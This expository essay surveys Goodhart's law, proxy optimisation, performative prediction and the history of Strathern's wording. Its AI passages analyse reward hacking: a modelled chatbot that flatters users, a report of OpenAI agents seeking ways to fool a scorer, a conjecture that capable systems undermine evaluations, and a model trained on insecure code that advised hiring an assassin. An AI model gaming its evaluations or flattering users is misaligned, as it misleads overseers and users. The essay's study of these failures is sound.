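- The person checks the robot regularly and gives it a new proxy or switches it off. If the robot may waste resources, this guarantees nothing, since it could destroy any amount of well-being for a sliver of revenue before the next check. If it never wastes them, the person can keep choosing the attributes that currently give the most utility for the resources they use. Utility then rises for as long as the robot changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up.
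- The person combines the two. The robot trades between the most and the least valuable attributes at each moment and leaves everything else alone. This leads to the best possible state, given some further assumptions about the shapes of utility and the constraint.

The last two remedies require the person to know how much each attribute matters at each moment. Neth objects that anyone who could measure all that would hardly need a proxy. Even if Neth is right, a robot in the example does better by optimising less hard, because utility peaks when the proxy is at 10 out of a possible 14.1. Optimising less hard resembles paying a low bonus for test scores. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the model among works on limiting optimisation power.

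### Nguyen's complaint about metrics

Neth uses the same model to examine what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture, in which people replace their complex values with a simplified metric, such as step counts for health or citation counts for good research. Nguyen objects that the metric distorts their values. Neth agrees that something goes wrong, but notes that every proxy leaves something out and that proxies can still help people decide. For Neth, the question is when maximising a proxy leads to bad outcomes.

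Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition does not settle this, because it is neither sufficient nor necessary for harm. Suppose happiness and beauty both start at 2, so utility is 4. The condition holds, yet maximising happiness alone raises utility to 4.25, because beauty cannot fall below 0. The condition also excludes any utility function with a lowest possible value. Utility can be compressed into a scale from 0 to 1 without changing the ranking of states. The robot then does the same harm as before, but the condition no longer holds.

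Neth proposes a replacement condition called Actual Balance. It holds if some attribute outside the proxy is now above its minimum, and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present. Since the robot pushes every omitted attribute to its minimum, it must then leave things worse than before. For example, if happiness and beauty both start at 3, utility is 6. No feasible state without beauty gives more than 4.25, so the condition holds.

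Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion, but it gives people a question to ask about a particular metric. Neth's example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. The question is whether the department would be worse off than it is now if its papers had no significance, however many it published. If so, it should not maximise the number.

The condition is also stronger than the argument needs. In the recommendation example, if well-being alone fell to zero, the other three attributes could still add up to 17.3, more than the 16 at the start. The same is true of diversity, so Actual Balance fails. Yet maximising the proxy still lowers utility, to 14.1. It would be enough to assume that losing all the omitted attributes together is worse than the starting point.

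Neth describes the result as a "decision-theoretic vindication" of the idea that value capture is bad, but the result covers only part of Nguyen's complaint. Neth's model keeps utility fixed and measures the harm by the values people had at the start, whereas Nguyen is concerned with people whose values change. For example, a captured department may look at its growing list of papers and believe that research is going well.

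The remedy Neth finds most plausible is to stop optimising when things start to get worse, which requires people who can tell that they are getting worse. Neth notes that this may be hard because the effects may be delayed or have other causes. Value capture makes it harder, since people may have come to judge how things are going by the metric itself.

### Five axioms and a distortion index

The boldest claim comes from Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They write that reward hacking is inevitable for any optimised AI agent, given five axioms that no alignment researcher should be able to deny:

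1. The quality of an output has more than one dimension.
2. The evaluation has fewer dimensions than quality does.
3. The evaluation affects how the system divides its effort.
4. Effort is limited.
5. The number of dimensions grows faster than the number of tools a system can use, because tools interact in pairs.

The first four lead to the main result. Let wᵢ be how much the designer values quality i and rᵢ the weight the evaluation gives it. A number λ between 0 and 1 measures how far the evaluation, and not the designer's own values, drives the system. Wang and Huang suppose that the system acts as if it gave each measured quality a weight of λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ and each unmeasured quality a weight of only (1 − λ)wᵢ. The distortion index, D, is this weight divided by the true one:

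D = λrᵢ/wᵢ + (1 − λ) if the evaluation measures the quality, and 1 − λ if it doesn't

Suppose a chatbot has 3 units of effort to divide among accuracy, pleasing the user and admitting doubt. The designer values all three at 1, each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, and λ is 0.5. The ideal split is 1 unit each.

| Quality | Evaluation's weight | Distortion index | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
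| Accuracy | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Pleasing the user | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.97 |
| Admitting doubt | none | 0.50 | 0.32 |

The chatbot flatters, and the total value is 2.81 instead of 3. A reward model is software, so its designers can calculate how it weighs each part of a task before release, which an employer can seldom do with a human performance review. Estimating wᵢ and λ is harder. Wang and Huang suggest surveying users to estimate wᵢ and comparing behaviour with and without evaluation to estimate λ.

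The index ranks equally valuable qualities correctly if they are equally easy to produce. But the paper also wrongly states that a measured quality gets too little effort whenever its index is below 1. If the evaluation gave accuracy and pleasing the user a weight of 0.9 each, both would have an index of 0.95 but would still get 1.32 units of effort instead of 1, because the effort withdrawn from admitting doubt shifts to them.

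The result comes mostly from the formula for the weights, which gives unmeasured qualities the lowest index by construction, so with a fixed budget they must lose effort. The formula is not one of the axioms, though Wang and Huang do label it an assumption, and the axioms alone do not imply the result. Suppose the evaluation were a single score that happened to equal the designer's true valuation of the output. The score has one dimension and quality has three, so the second axiom is satisfied, but a system that maximised the score would do exactly what the designer wanted. The result therefore also depends on the claim that real evaluations omit things designers care about, which is surely true but is an observation about evaluations, not a theorem.

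The "equilibrium" in the title is only the system's best response to fixed weights, and no other party in the model responds to the system. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the principal expects the agent to shift effort and so chooses a smaller bonus. If Wang and Huang's model included such a principal, the best policy would be to offer almost no reward, as with the home builder. Cutting the evaluation's weights in the table by nine-tenths, for example, would give chatbot efforts of 0.97, 1.16 and 0.88 and a total value of 2.99. Wang and Huang instead recommend measuring more qualities and increasing the weight the system puts on the designer's values.

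Wang and Huang use the fifth axiom to argue that agents with many tools will hack more. Suppose each tool adds one quality worth checking, and one pair of tools in five adds another. With 10 tools there are 19 qualities, and checking each tool separately covers about half of them. With 100 tools there are 1,090, and this covers only 9%. But this calculation treats every interaction as equally important, and a single test of whether the finished work does its job can catch many bad interactions at once. They reply that such a test yields only one number, but the earlier example shows that one number is enough if it changes with everything that matters.

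Finally, they conjecture that a sufficiently capable system goes beyond shifting effort between qualities and starts to undermine the evaluation. They call the first stage the Goodhart regime and the second the Campbell regime, and acknowledge that their proof is incomplete. In July, OpenAI's agents searched for ways to fool a scorer, which fits the Campbell regime. But the conjecture leaves out Campbell's other worry, the damage to the activity being measured.

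### What a worker has and an AI system lacks

Workers have their own aims, and pay gives them a reason to serve someone else's. They can refuse the contract or leave. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recognized that AI differs because designers set the system's goal and in principle share it. They argued that a conflict of interest still arises when the stated reward differs from what people want. They also acknowledged that fines and lost reputation would be hard to apply to machines.

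*Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) stretches the comparison further. It describes a language model as implicitly accepting or rejecting a contract, and counts failure to converge on the desired output as rejection. But a model that fails to learn has not rejected a contract. It has no wage to compare with another offer, so the part of contract theory that explains why agents accept bad terms or demand better ones does not apply.

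A second difference is that training adds a gap between the reward and whatever the trained system ends up pursuing. The teacher reads her contract and the economist knows what she wants, so the only gap in her case is between the contract and the school's goals. Hadfield and Koh (2025) write in *An Economy of AI Agents* that although AI agents are optimisers, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". They cite an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write insecure code, and the model then also suggested that a user with marital trouble hire an assassin, though nothing in the training concerned marriages. A contract theorist could explain why a programmer paid by the line writes careless code, but not why the programmer would then give murderous advice. Hadfield and Koh conclude that economists cannot simply relabel the people in their models as AI agents and will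 need new methods.

Effort costs also differ between teachers and AI systems. In the first example, k is positive because a teacher gets tired and has limited hours, so the bonus harms thinking skills. An AI system has limited computation for any one answer too, which is the budget in Wang and Huang's model. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) instead represents a system's limits as constraints on the outputs it can produce, which link the dimensions of an output much as a worker's costs link tasks. Neither approach covers training, when practice on one task changes how well the system does others. Practice at tested coding problems might improve its untested work, in which case k is negative and the designer should reward test performance more. But it might instead teach the system to special-case the tests. In the theory, k is the number to measure, but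 these papers do not measure it. As a relevant experiment, Wang and Huang propose giving the same model more and more tools to see whether its unmeasured qualities suffer.

The case for weak incentives depends on what the agent does without them. An untrained neural network does nothing useful, so a fixed wage would get its designers nothing. A language model is closer to the teacher, because it picks up many useful habits from learning to predict human writing before anyone rewards it. Light reward training might then work like a small bonus. But in the 1991 model the teacher's liking for her work stays the same whatever the school pays her, and Wang and Huang likewise hold λ fixed when the evaluation changes. Reward training alters the habits themselves, so a designer who rewards the tested task too strongly may lose the useful habits that the weak-incentive result relies on.

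Another remedy in the 1991 paper may transfer better to machine learning. Holmstrom and Milgrom advise employers to put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, with strong incentives only in the first. Schools can rarely divide teaching this way, but a company can more easily train one copy of a model hard on tests and keep a more lightly trained copy for work that needs judgement. This helps only where the tasks are separable.

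## Performative prediction and the older social science of self-altering forecasts

A forecast can change what it forecasts even when nobody is cheating. If a route-finding app shows a road as clear, drivers switch to it and the road fills up. Long before machine learning, economists and sociologists asked whether a public forecast could be right under such conditions. In 2020 a group of computer scientists took up the question under the name performative prediction, meaning prediction that changes the outcomes or the population it predicts.

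### Can a public forecast come true?

The economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped to found game theory, argued in a 1928 thesis that economic theory and statistics alone could not forecast the economy. He reasoned that people would act on any forecast with enough authority and reach, and so change the result. Astronomers do not have this problem, since a comet's path does not depend on what they publish. Morgenstern also argued that a single dominant forecaster would disturb the economy more than several competing ones.

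Other forecasts bring about the result they describe. In 1948, the sociologist Robert K. Merton described how depositors who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. In *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie sees the same pattern in the American stock market crash of October 1987. Banks stopped lending to securities firms because they feared the firms would go bankrupt, which made bankruptcy more likely. Federal Reserve officials helped end the panic by phoning bankers and pressing them to keep lending.

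In 1954 two papers gave Morgenstern a mathematical answer. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, wrote about prices and distinguished private predictions, which affect nothing, from public ones, which may. Herbert Simon wrote about elections, where some voters rally to the candidate who is ahead in the forecasts and others to the underdog. Both papers showed that if the outcome varies with the published forecast without any jumps, at least one forecast would still come true if published. On a square graph with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, any line drawn from the left edge to the right without lifting the pencil must touch the diagonal where the forecast equals the outcome.

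Suppose a candidate would win 62% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and loses a fifth of a point for every point by which the published forecast exceeds 50%, because some of her supporters stay at home. If a pollster publishes 62%, she gets 59.6%. The forecast p that comes true satisfies

p = 62 − 0.2(p − 50), so p = 60

The argument proves that such a forecast exists but doesn't show how to find it. To find it, the pollster has to know how strongly voters react to the forecast, much as Hennessy and Goodhart's statistician has to know the cost of lying.

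Later economists disagreed about how often a correct forecast exists. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a model of a whole economy under uncertainty and concluded that there may be none, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still held that at least one exists in most cases of self-defeating forecasts. Meanwhile, many economists had adopted the rational expectations approach, which assumes that people in a model expect what the model implies, so its predictions already allow for their reactions.

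### Option prices and the formula that described them

A theory can also change the thing it describes. A call option gives its holder the right to buy an asset at a set price by a certain date. In 1973, the year the Chicago Board Options Exchange opened, Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what an option is worth, and Robert C. Merton, the sociologist's son, published his own work on the theory.

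MacKenzie and Yuval Millo studied the exchange in *Constructing a market, performing theory* (2003). They agreed that the theory came to describe prices well, but not because prices had already followed it. Traders used it to find options that looked too cheap or too expensive, and their trades moved prices towards the formula. The market also changed in ways that made the theory's assumptions more accurate. Merton's version, for example, assumes that traders can adjust their holdings at every instant, which no market in 1973 came close to allowing. Brisset, who has written a critical article on the study, dates the formula's success to the period from 1973 to 1987.

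It is hard to say how much of the fit the theory caused. Mixon (2009) found that the jump in options trading was not matched by a jump in every aspect of pricing, and concluded that the model refined what traders were already doing. Some of MacKenzie's own research also suggests this. *An Equation and Its Worlds* (MacKenzie, 2003) describes how Edward Thorp began looking for overpriced options in 1967, using a formula that differed from Black and Scholes's only by a discount factor.

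The sociologist Kieran Healy (2006), in *MacKenzie's Engine*, pointed out a different weakness. People make markets, so in a loose sense everything in a market is "performed", and a claim that is true of everything is not very interesting. MacKenzie rejects the opposite extreme, which he called the "crude claim", that any formula would have worked if people with enough authority had proposed it. The interesting cases lie in between, and identifying one requires evidence that prices would have been different without the theory.

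In the options market, traders' use of a model seems to have strengthened a statistical regularity, which is the opposite of what Goodhart's law would suggest. The law may not apply, since the traders wanted profits and were not trying to control prices. MacKenzie and Bamford's *Counterperformativity* describes something closer to the law. Its title refers to cases where using a model "actively undermines the postulates of the model". For example, a bank's risk model might assume that investors sell independently of one another. If many banks adopt it, they will all sell on the same signal.

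### Performative risk

Machine learning researchers already called changes in the data after a model goes into use "distribution shift", and they routinely responded by retraining the model. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) argued that the model itself often causes the shift. In their example, a bank that judges an applicant risky charges a high interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default.

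Ordinary training assumes one fixed distribution of data and looks for the model with the lowest expected loss on it, loss being a measure of error. Perdomo and colleagues let the distribution depend on the model in use. If θ stands for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that result from using it, then

performative risk of θ = expected loss of θ on data from D(θ)

A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that result from deploying the first. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, where each model is judged on the data that would result from its own deployment.

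One of their examples, recast as lending, shows the difference. Suppose a lender predicts which borrowers will pay late, and half of them have a warning sign on their record. The model gives these borrowers a 0.5 + θ probability of paying late and the rest 0.5 − θ. If the lender treated everybody alike, the true probabilities would be 0.7 and 0.3. But it charges borrowers more if it thinks they are risky and less if it doesn't, which moves the true probabilities to 0.7 + 0.2θ and 0.3 − 0.2θ.

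| Model | θ | Predicted late payment, with warning sign | Actual late payment, with warning sign | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the old data | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The stable model's predictions come true, like the pollster's 60%. The optimal model overstates the risk associated with the warning sign, which raises the interest rate for borrowers who have it and lowers the rate for the others. The first group then pays late more often and the second less often, so both become easier to predict. The lender gains a little accuracy, while borrowers with the warning sign pay more interest. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025) reports a similar tendency. Compared with ordinary training, minimising performative risk may favour more biased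 estimates or push average outcomes towards extremes.

Stability and optimality also apply to the earlier lender whose borrowers gamed their records. The slope of 0.68 was stable, and the flatter slope of 0.59 was optimal. In the table, however, the optimum is steeper than the stable rule because the predictions are self-fulfilling. Perdomo and colleagues show that strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction, and that its Stackelberg solution is the performative optimum.

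### When retraining settles down

If the lender in the table keeps retraining on the latest data, each new θ is 0.2 plus a fifth of the previous one. Starting from 0.20, θ rises to 0.24, 0.248 and then 0.2496, closing four-fifths of the remaining gap to 0.25 in each round.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges like this under three conditions:

- The loss curves upwards by at least some amount, γ, so that every set of data has one clearly best model.
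- A change in the data alters the slope of the loss by at most β per unit.
- A change in the model alters the data by at most ε per unit, and ε is smaller than γ/β.

Each round of retraining then shrinks the distance to the stable model to at most εβ/γ times its previous value. If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

Suppose a route-finding app publishes the chance that a road will be jammed. If the forecast is 50% or more, everybody avoids the road and it stays clear. If the forecast is lower, everybody takes the road and it jams. An app that retrains on yesterday's traffic will alternate between 100% and 0%. No forecast is stable, and the one with the smallest error is exactly 50%, which is off by 50 percentage points every day. Retraining also failed to settle in one simulation by Björkegren and colleagues.

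Retraining finds a stable model rather than an optimal one, but the two are close when people react weakly to its predictions. In the table, switching from the stable model to the optimal one reduces the error by only about 2%.

The theory gives little information about how strongly people actually react. Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on real credit records, but they simulated the borrowers' reactions with a formula that assumes quadratic costs. The basic theory also assumes that a given model always produces the same data, no matter how often a company uses it or which models it used before. That assumption fails when people gradually learn how a score works or lose trust in it, though later researchers have extended the theory to some such cases.

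### What the computer scientists credit to others

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023, published 2025) traces its subject back to Morgenstern. They call the 1954 result the "GMS theorem", after Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon, and describe the retraining theorem as its counterpart for machine learning. They write that the economists' work on the problem "was lost on the development of statistics and machine learning".

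They blame the way learning theory defines its task, which assumes that the process generating the data is fixed and that the choice of model affects only how well the predictions fit. A model that also affects the data can reduce its error either by fitting the current data better or by changing the data, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning and steering. Suppose the lender in the table is using the stable model and considers switching to the optimal one. On today's data the new model has an error of 0.194, against 0.188 for the old one, so it would fail any ordinary test. After the switch, its error would fall to 0.183. That drop of 0.011 comes from changing the borrowers, which a theory that assumes one fixed set of data cannot account for.

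The survey lists three differences from the earlier economics. First, the economists assumed that a forecaster could be exactly right if the forecast stayed private. Under that assumption, a public forecast that comes true has no error, so a stable forecast is also optimal. Second, machine learning allows predictions to change people's recorded characteristics as well as their outcomes. Third, machine learning considers how people react to predictions about themselves, while the economists considered a single forecast for a whole economy.

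Hardt and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that their framework leaves out some of what sociologists and philosophers mean by performativity. In MacKenzie's case, people changed the market by applying a theory rather than through any particular prediction. The philosopher Ian Hacking described a "looping effect", in which classifying people creates and alters the categories, but in the lending example the meaning of "pays late" stays the same.

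Mendler-Dünner's slides for an overview talk, *Performative Prediction*, also lose some detail from MacKenzie and Millo's account of option theory. They quote the two as saying that the theory succeeded because it "pushed the market to conform to its predictions". Those words are not in the published abstract, which says that the theory succeeded because traders used it and because the market changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate. Only the first cause clearly matches the idea of a prediction that causes its own outcome.

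The field has also borrowed from economics the assumption that one perfectly rational person can represent everyone, along with some old criticisms of it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite economists and sociologists who object to this assumption, and report problems that computer scientists have found with it. For example, if even a small share of people do not respond strategically to a classifier, there may be no stable classifier.

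### Forecasts that are accurate but unhelpful

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, returns to Grunberg and Modigliani's 1954 question of whether a public forecast can be accurate when people react to it. Their proof required the outcome to vary continuously with the forecast, and it gave no method for finding an accurate one. Perdomo supplies a method that works however people react, as long as the outcome lies within a fixed range.

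The standard of accuracy is calibration, which means that of all the cases given a 70% chance, 70% happen. Perdomo asks for this to hold within chosen groups of people as well as overall. The method is as follows:

1. Publish a forecast and see what happens.
2. For the next forecast, choose the level at which past errors on similar cases and similar forecasts cancel out.
3. After many rounds, keep all the forecasting rules used so far and pick one at random for each new case.

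The guaranteed error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes about four times as many rounds.

The app can solve the problem of the jammed road by randomizing its forecast, publishing 50% on a random half of days and 49.9% on the others. The road is clear on the 50% days and jammed on the rest, so it is jammed half the time, almost exactly as forecast. But anyone who noticed the difference between the two numbers would know each morning whether to take the road. Perdomo's guarantee therefore covers only tests that treat nearly equal forecasts nearly alike.

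So Morgenstern was wrong about accuracy, at least for forecasts of this kind. But Perdomo warns that accurate forecasts may be worthless. Suppose an event is one percentage point more likely than the forecast when the forecast is 50% or less, and one point less likely when the forecast is higher. A forecaster who mixes forecasts of 50% and just above 50% is almost perfectly calibrated but has a mean squared error of about 0.25, the worst possible. A forecast of 0% makes the event happen 1% of the time, and a forecast of 100% makes it happen 99% of the time, so either has a mean squared error of only 0.01.

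The forecaster could not discover the better options from its own data. Perdomo proves that for yes-or-no outcomes, forecasts calibrated in this way are also stable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

The example also shows that better accuracy would not be enough. If the event is a heart attack, a forecast of 0% is far better for people than a forecast of 100%, even though both have the same error. Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, call accuracy "a paradoxical notion" when predictions lead to interventions. A school that identifies pupils likely to drop out wants to help them and so prove the prediction wrong. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), an overview of the field, makes the same point about predicting illness. One remedy is to build the desired outcome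 into the loss, but somebody then has to decide what is desirable, and a badly chosen loss is itself a poor proxy.

Perdomo's result assumes that forecasts change outcomes and leave people's recorded characteristics alone, while Hennessy and Goodhart assume the reverse. The result therefore covers a heart patient who gives up smoking after a warning, but not gaming, such as a borrower overstating her income. Perdomo does not cite Jordan's 1980 paper, which gave reasons to doubt that a correct forecast always exists.

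### Performative power

*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022), by some of the same researchers, offers economists an idea in return. It defines a firm's performative power as the largest average change the firm could cause in people's data by choosing among a given set of actions. An investigator has to specify the people, the actions and how to measure change. If the data record which link each person clicks, and the firm's most effective action would change the choice of 30 people in 100, its performative power is 0.3.

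Hardt and colleagues designed performative power with digital platforms in mind. Economists who study competition usually start by defining a market and often look at prices, which is difficult with a search engine or a video site. Measuring performative power requires neither. In a simple model, Hardt and colleagues found that it behaves as an economist would expect of market power. It is highest for a monopoly, falls when people have other options, and is zero when two firms offer perfectly interchangeable services. The last result matches Joseph Bertrand's 1883 finding that two sellers of identical goods are enough to compete away all profit. A firm that can personalise its predictions has more performative power. Hardt and colleagues compare a firm with none to a price taker, which has to accept the market price, and a firm with a lot to a price maker.

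Their main illustration is the European Commission's 2017 decision that Google had unfairly favoured its own price-comparison service in search results. In experiments with a browser extension, Mendler-Dünner and co-authors found that moving the top result down could distort its traffic by as much as 66%. Suppose that a rival service gets 80% of its visitors from Google, and that 70% of those visitors come while it is one of the top two results. Taking the effect to be a fifth smaller, to allow for the second position, Google could influence

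0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66 ≈ 0.30

or about 30% of the rival's traffic. The 80% is close to a figure in the Commission's decision, but the 70% is an assumption.

Performative power measures how much a firm could influence people's behavior, not whether that influence would be harmful. An app that could persuade millions of drivers to avoid a flooded road would have a lot of performative power. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner accept that the measure's legal relevance depends on how an investigator sets it up.

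People can also steer the firm. The survey describes groups who agree to put the same unusual signal in their data, so that a model trained on it learns to link the signal with a result they want. If 1% of users take part and the signal occurs in only 0.01% of other people's data, the strategy works at least 99% of the time, assuming the firm's model fits its data as well as possible.

It is not clear that economists have taken up performative power. The 2022 paper's discussion of its use in competition policy is only speculative. The survey still lists as future work how the measure behaves when firms enter a market, merge or share owners. The people who invented the concept also made the Google calculation. At least some economists have come across the concept, since the economist Maximilian Kasy hosts Mendler-Dünner's slides on his website.

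The slides also cite existing studies that measure such effects under other names, so economists may not feel the need for the new concept. Anderson and Magruder found that an extra half-star on Yelp makes restaurants sell out 49% more often. Narayanan and Kalyanam found that an advertisement in second place on Google gets 21% fewer clicks than one in first place. The new concept lets Hardt and colleagues move from the effect of one change to a claim about the firm, by treating estimates like these as lower bounds on a platform's power.

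## Marilyn Strathern's sentence and what it left out

The best-known version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...", comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article about British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. She wanted to know how assessment changes the people and institutions being assessed, a subject close to that of performative prediction. The sentence on its own conveys little of this, and it also leaves out part of what Goodhart had noticed in 1975.

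### Audit in British universities

Strathern had direct experience of audit. According to Corsín Jiménez's *In Relation* (2019), she became professor of social anthropology at Manchester in 1985 and had to lead the department through the government's first full Research Assessment Exercise, a national audit of the quality of universities' research. She moved to a chair at Cambridge in 1993.

Her article is about what she and others called the "audit explosion", the spread of procedures for evaluating performance. She argued that audit does more than monitor, because "it has a life of its own that jeopardizes the life it audits". Unintended Consequences' *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart’s Law)* quotes passages that illustrate this. Inspectors of teaching looked at a department's procedures for teaching and examining, not at what its students knew. The research exercise did rate research,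 but it also assessed the department itself, on the assumption that good research comes out of a good "research culture". Strathern compared this to giving exam candidates marks for bringing their pencils.

Strathern presented universities as partly responsible for the practice, because they had helped to invent it. Cambridge developed formal examinations in the eighteenth century, and a 1792 proposal would have given every answer a numerical mark so that examiners could name the best candidate "Number One". Once performance had a number, people could set targets for it, and she called the result "a new morality of attainment".

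Strathern's famous sentence comes at this point, and she illustrates it with the upper-second-class degree, or 2.1, the second-highest class a British student can get. The more people expect a 2.1, she writes, "the poorer it becomes as a discriminator of individual performances".

Some arithmetic shows what she meant. Suppose half of all students get a 2.1 or better. If an employer picks two graduates at random, there is a 50% chance that one is above the line and the other below it. If 80% of students clear the line, the chance is 32%, and if 95% do, it is under 10%. (The rule does not hold for a rare grade. If only 20% of students clear the line, the chance is also 32%, so the 2.1 would at first become a better discriminator as more people got it.)

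The students in this example may simply have learned more, without anyone cheating or the examiners lowering their standards. A 2.1 then still shows that a student has reached a certain standard, but it no longer helps an employer choose between graduates. If the university wanted everybody to reach that standard, it has succeeded.

### Hoskin's history of accountability

Strathern did not claim the idea as her own. She took the name Goodhart's law from Keith Hoskin, a historian of accounting, whose 1996 chapter on "the 'awful idea of accountability'" has nearly the same sentence as hers: "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Her version is easier to remember, which is probably why people stopped mentioning Hoskin. Michael McIntyre, a Cambridge mathematician, correctly credited Hoskin early on. McIntyre's (2000) web page about the law described Strathern as "following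 Hoskin" and restating the law "more succinctly and more generally".

Hoskin had been working on the history behind the sentence for at least a decade. In *Accounting and the Examination* (1986), Hoskin and Macve argued that the power of accounting grew out of the examinations and discipline of medieval universities. They used the French philosopher Michel Foucault's idea that institutions gain power over people by collecting knowledge about them to explain new accounting methods in the late Middle Ages, and why accountancy did not spread almost everywhere until the nineteenth century. So when Hoskin called Goodhart's law one of the overriding laws of the age, he was talking about accountability, which he considered a modern invention, and hardly at all about statistics.

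Strathern also credits Hoskin with the largest claim in her passage. In his view, accountability arose when people combined written, numerical assessment with a conflation of "is" and "ought". A mark of 58 describes what a student did in an exam. If the university defines improvement as higher marks, 58 also becomes the figure to beat next year, and a student who gets 58 again has fallen short, even though the mark may be as accurate as before.

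In Goodhart's problem, by contrast, the Bank of England watched the money stock because it seemed to track spending. Nobody thought that holding larger deposits made a company more virtuous.

### The wordings compared

Other wordings fall between Goodhart's and Strathern's. Alison Wolf, a professor who studies education, quoted the law in a talk for the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment as "Any measure used for control becomes unreliable", which combines Goodhart's "control" with the later authors' "measure".

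| Author | What fails | What sets it off | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodhart (1975) | an observed statistical regularity | pressure for control purposes | it tends to collapse |
| Hoskin (1996) | every measure | becoming a target | it becomes a bad measure |
| Strathern (1997) | a measure | becoming a target | it ceases to be a good measure |
| Wolf | any measure | use for control | it becomes unreliable |

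The change from "regularity" to "measure" matters most. A regularity connects two quantities, such as the money stock and incomes, while a measure is a single quantity. In 1973 the figure for M3 still accurately counted the deposits in M3, including those that companies made on the merry-go-round, but its relationship with incomes, prices and interest rates broke down. The shorter version leaves the reader to work out what the measure was a good measure of.

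"Control" and "target" differ too. Goodhart's wording covers a government that restricts ring sales to reduce births, even if it sets no figure for rings. It also describes using one thing to control another, whereas a target may simply be a figure for the thing somebody wants. The British episode hardly counts as a case of Goodhart's law under Strathern's wording, because M3 was not yet a published target. Goodhart also wrote that regularities "tend" to collapse, while the later versions state a rule without exceptions.

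The economist Dan Davies gives counterexamples to that rule in his essay *goodhart as epistemologist*. A thermostat measures a room's temperature and is set to keep it at a particular level, but the thermometer does not become less accurate. A government that wants to eliminate smallpox can set a target for the number of infections, and that number remains a very good sign of whether it is succeeding.

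The thermostat also shows how much the two wordings differ. Suppose an unheated house is always 5 degrees warmer than the air outside, so the owner can work out the outdoor temperature from a thermometer in the hall. If the owner then installs a thermostat and sets it to 20, the hall thermometer shows 20 whatever the weather. The regularity has collapsed because the owner used the heating to control one side of it, as one would expect from Goodhart's wording. But the thermometer measures the temperature of the hall as well as before, and the house is comfortable.

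The economics writer Noah Smith, whom Unintended Consequences quotes, prefers a version of the law in which financial assets become unreliable indicators of economic trends once a government regulates them. Smith points out that this requires only an effective policy, not a clever response from the public. A central bank that held money growth at exactly 5% a year would learn nothing about the economy from money growth.

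Smith also thinks that Goodhart's own wording is false because of the word "any". Populations that wash their hands more have less communicable disease, and this correlation still holds even though governments have used it for control, by making food workers wash their hands and teaching children to do the same. It holds because washing removes germs even when people are told to do it, whereas wedding rings do not cause births. The law is therefore most useful as a warning about correlations whose causes nobody has established. It also covers records that people can fake. If kitchen staff sign a hand-washing log without washing, the log will stop predicting illness, though washing will still prevent it.

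### Davies's objection

Davies also argues that Goodhart's law concerns policies that rely on proxies for the hidden "internal states of complex systems", as the British authorities relied on the money stock. (He mistakenly names M0, a very narrow measure of money, when the relationship that broke down was the one for M3, but this does not affect his argument.) He concludes that people who set targets should aim at the thing they care about, even if something related is much easier to measure. He would rename "teaching to the test" as "not testing for the outcomes you want".

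He also thinks that nobody can seriously oppose targets in general. In any organisation too large for a manager to keep in their head, somebody has to collect figures and act when they look wrong, which is hard to distinguish from having a target. Goodhart did not oppose targets either. Davies writes in *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* that Goodhart was one of the international advisers on the drafting of New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989, which began the modern practice of giving central banks a target for inflation itself.

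Davies goes further in that essay. He argues that an organisation's outputs are what it wants and its inputs are what it has to spend, so neither is a proxy and Goodhart's law applies to neither. He follows Stafford Beer, a British management theorist who thought a manager should agree on the output and resources with a unit and let it decide the rest. On this view, anyone who worries about Goodhart's law is probably interfering too much in how the work gets done, and gaming may be the unit's way of working around the interference.

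Davies admits that few managers can delegate to people they trust completely. He advises the rest to use several overlapping measures, replace them regularly, and treat a bad figure as a reason to investigate rather than to punish. Davies, an economist, took this advice from a summary by Anthropic's Claude that the writer Jennifer Pahlka had posted.

His account is weakest where it distinguishes direct measures from proxies. One of his readers replied that nobody can count smallpox cases, only the cases that doctors detect and report. Suppose a country has 1,000 cases and its districts report 800 of them. The government then threatens districts that have too many. A year later there are 900 cases, but frightened officials report only 450. The official figure has fallen by 44%, although the actual number of cases has fallen by only 10%. Strathern's wording describes this situation rather well.

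Davies accepts that outputs can be hard to measure accurately, but says this is a different problem from Goodhart's law. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A manager should replace a poor proxy with something closer to the goal, but needs somebody independent to do the counting if people are falsifying the count. The same reader gives the example of inflation targets, where it would be foolish to let the central bank compile the inflation figures.

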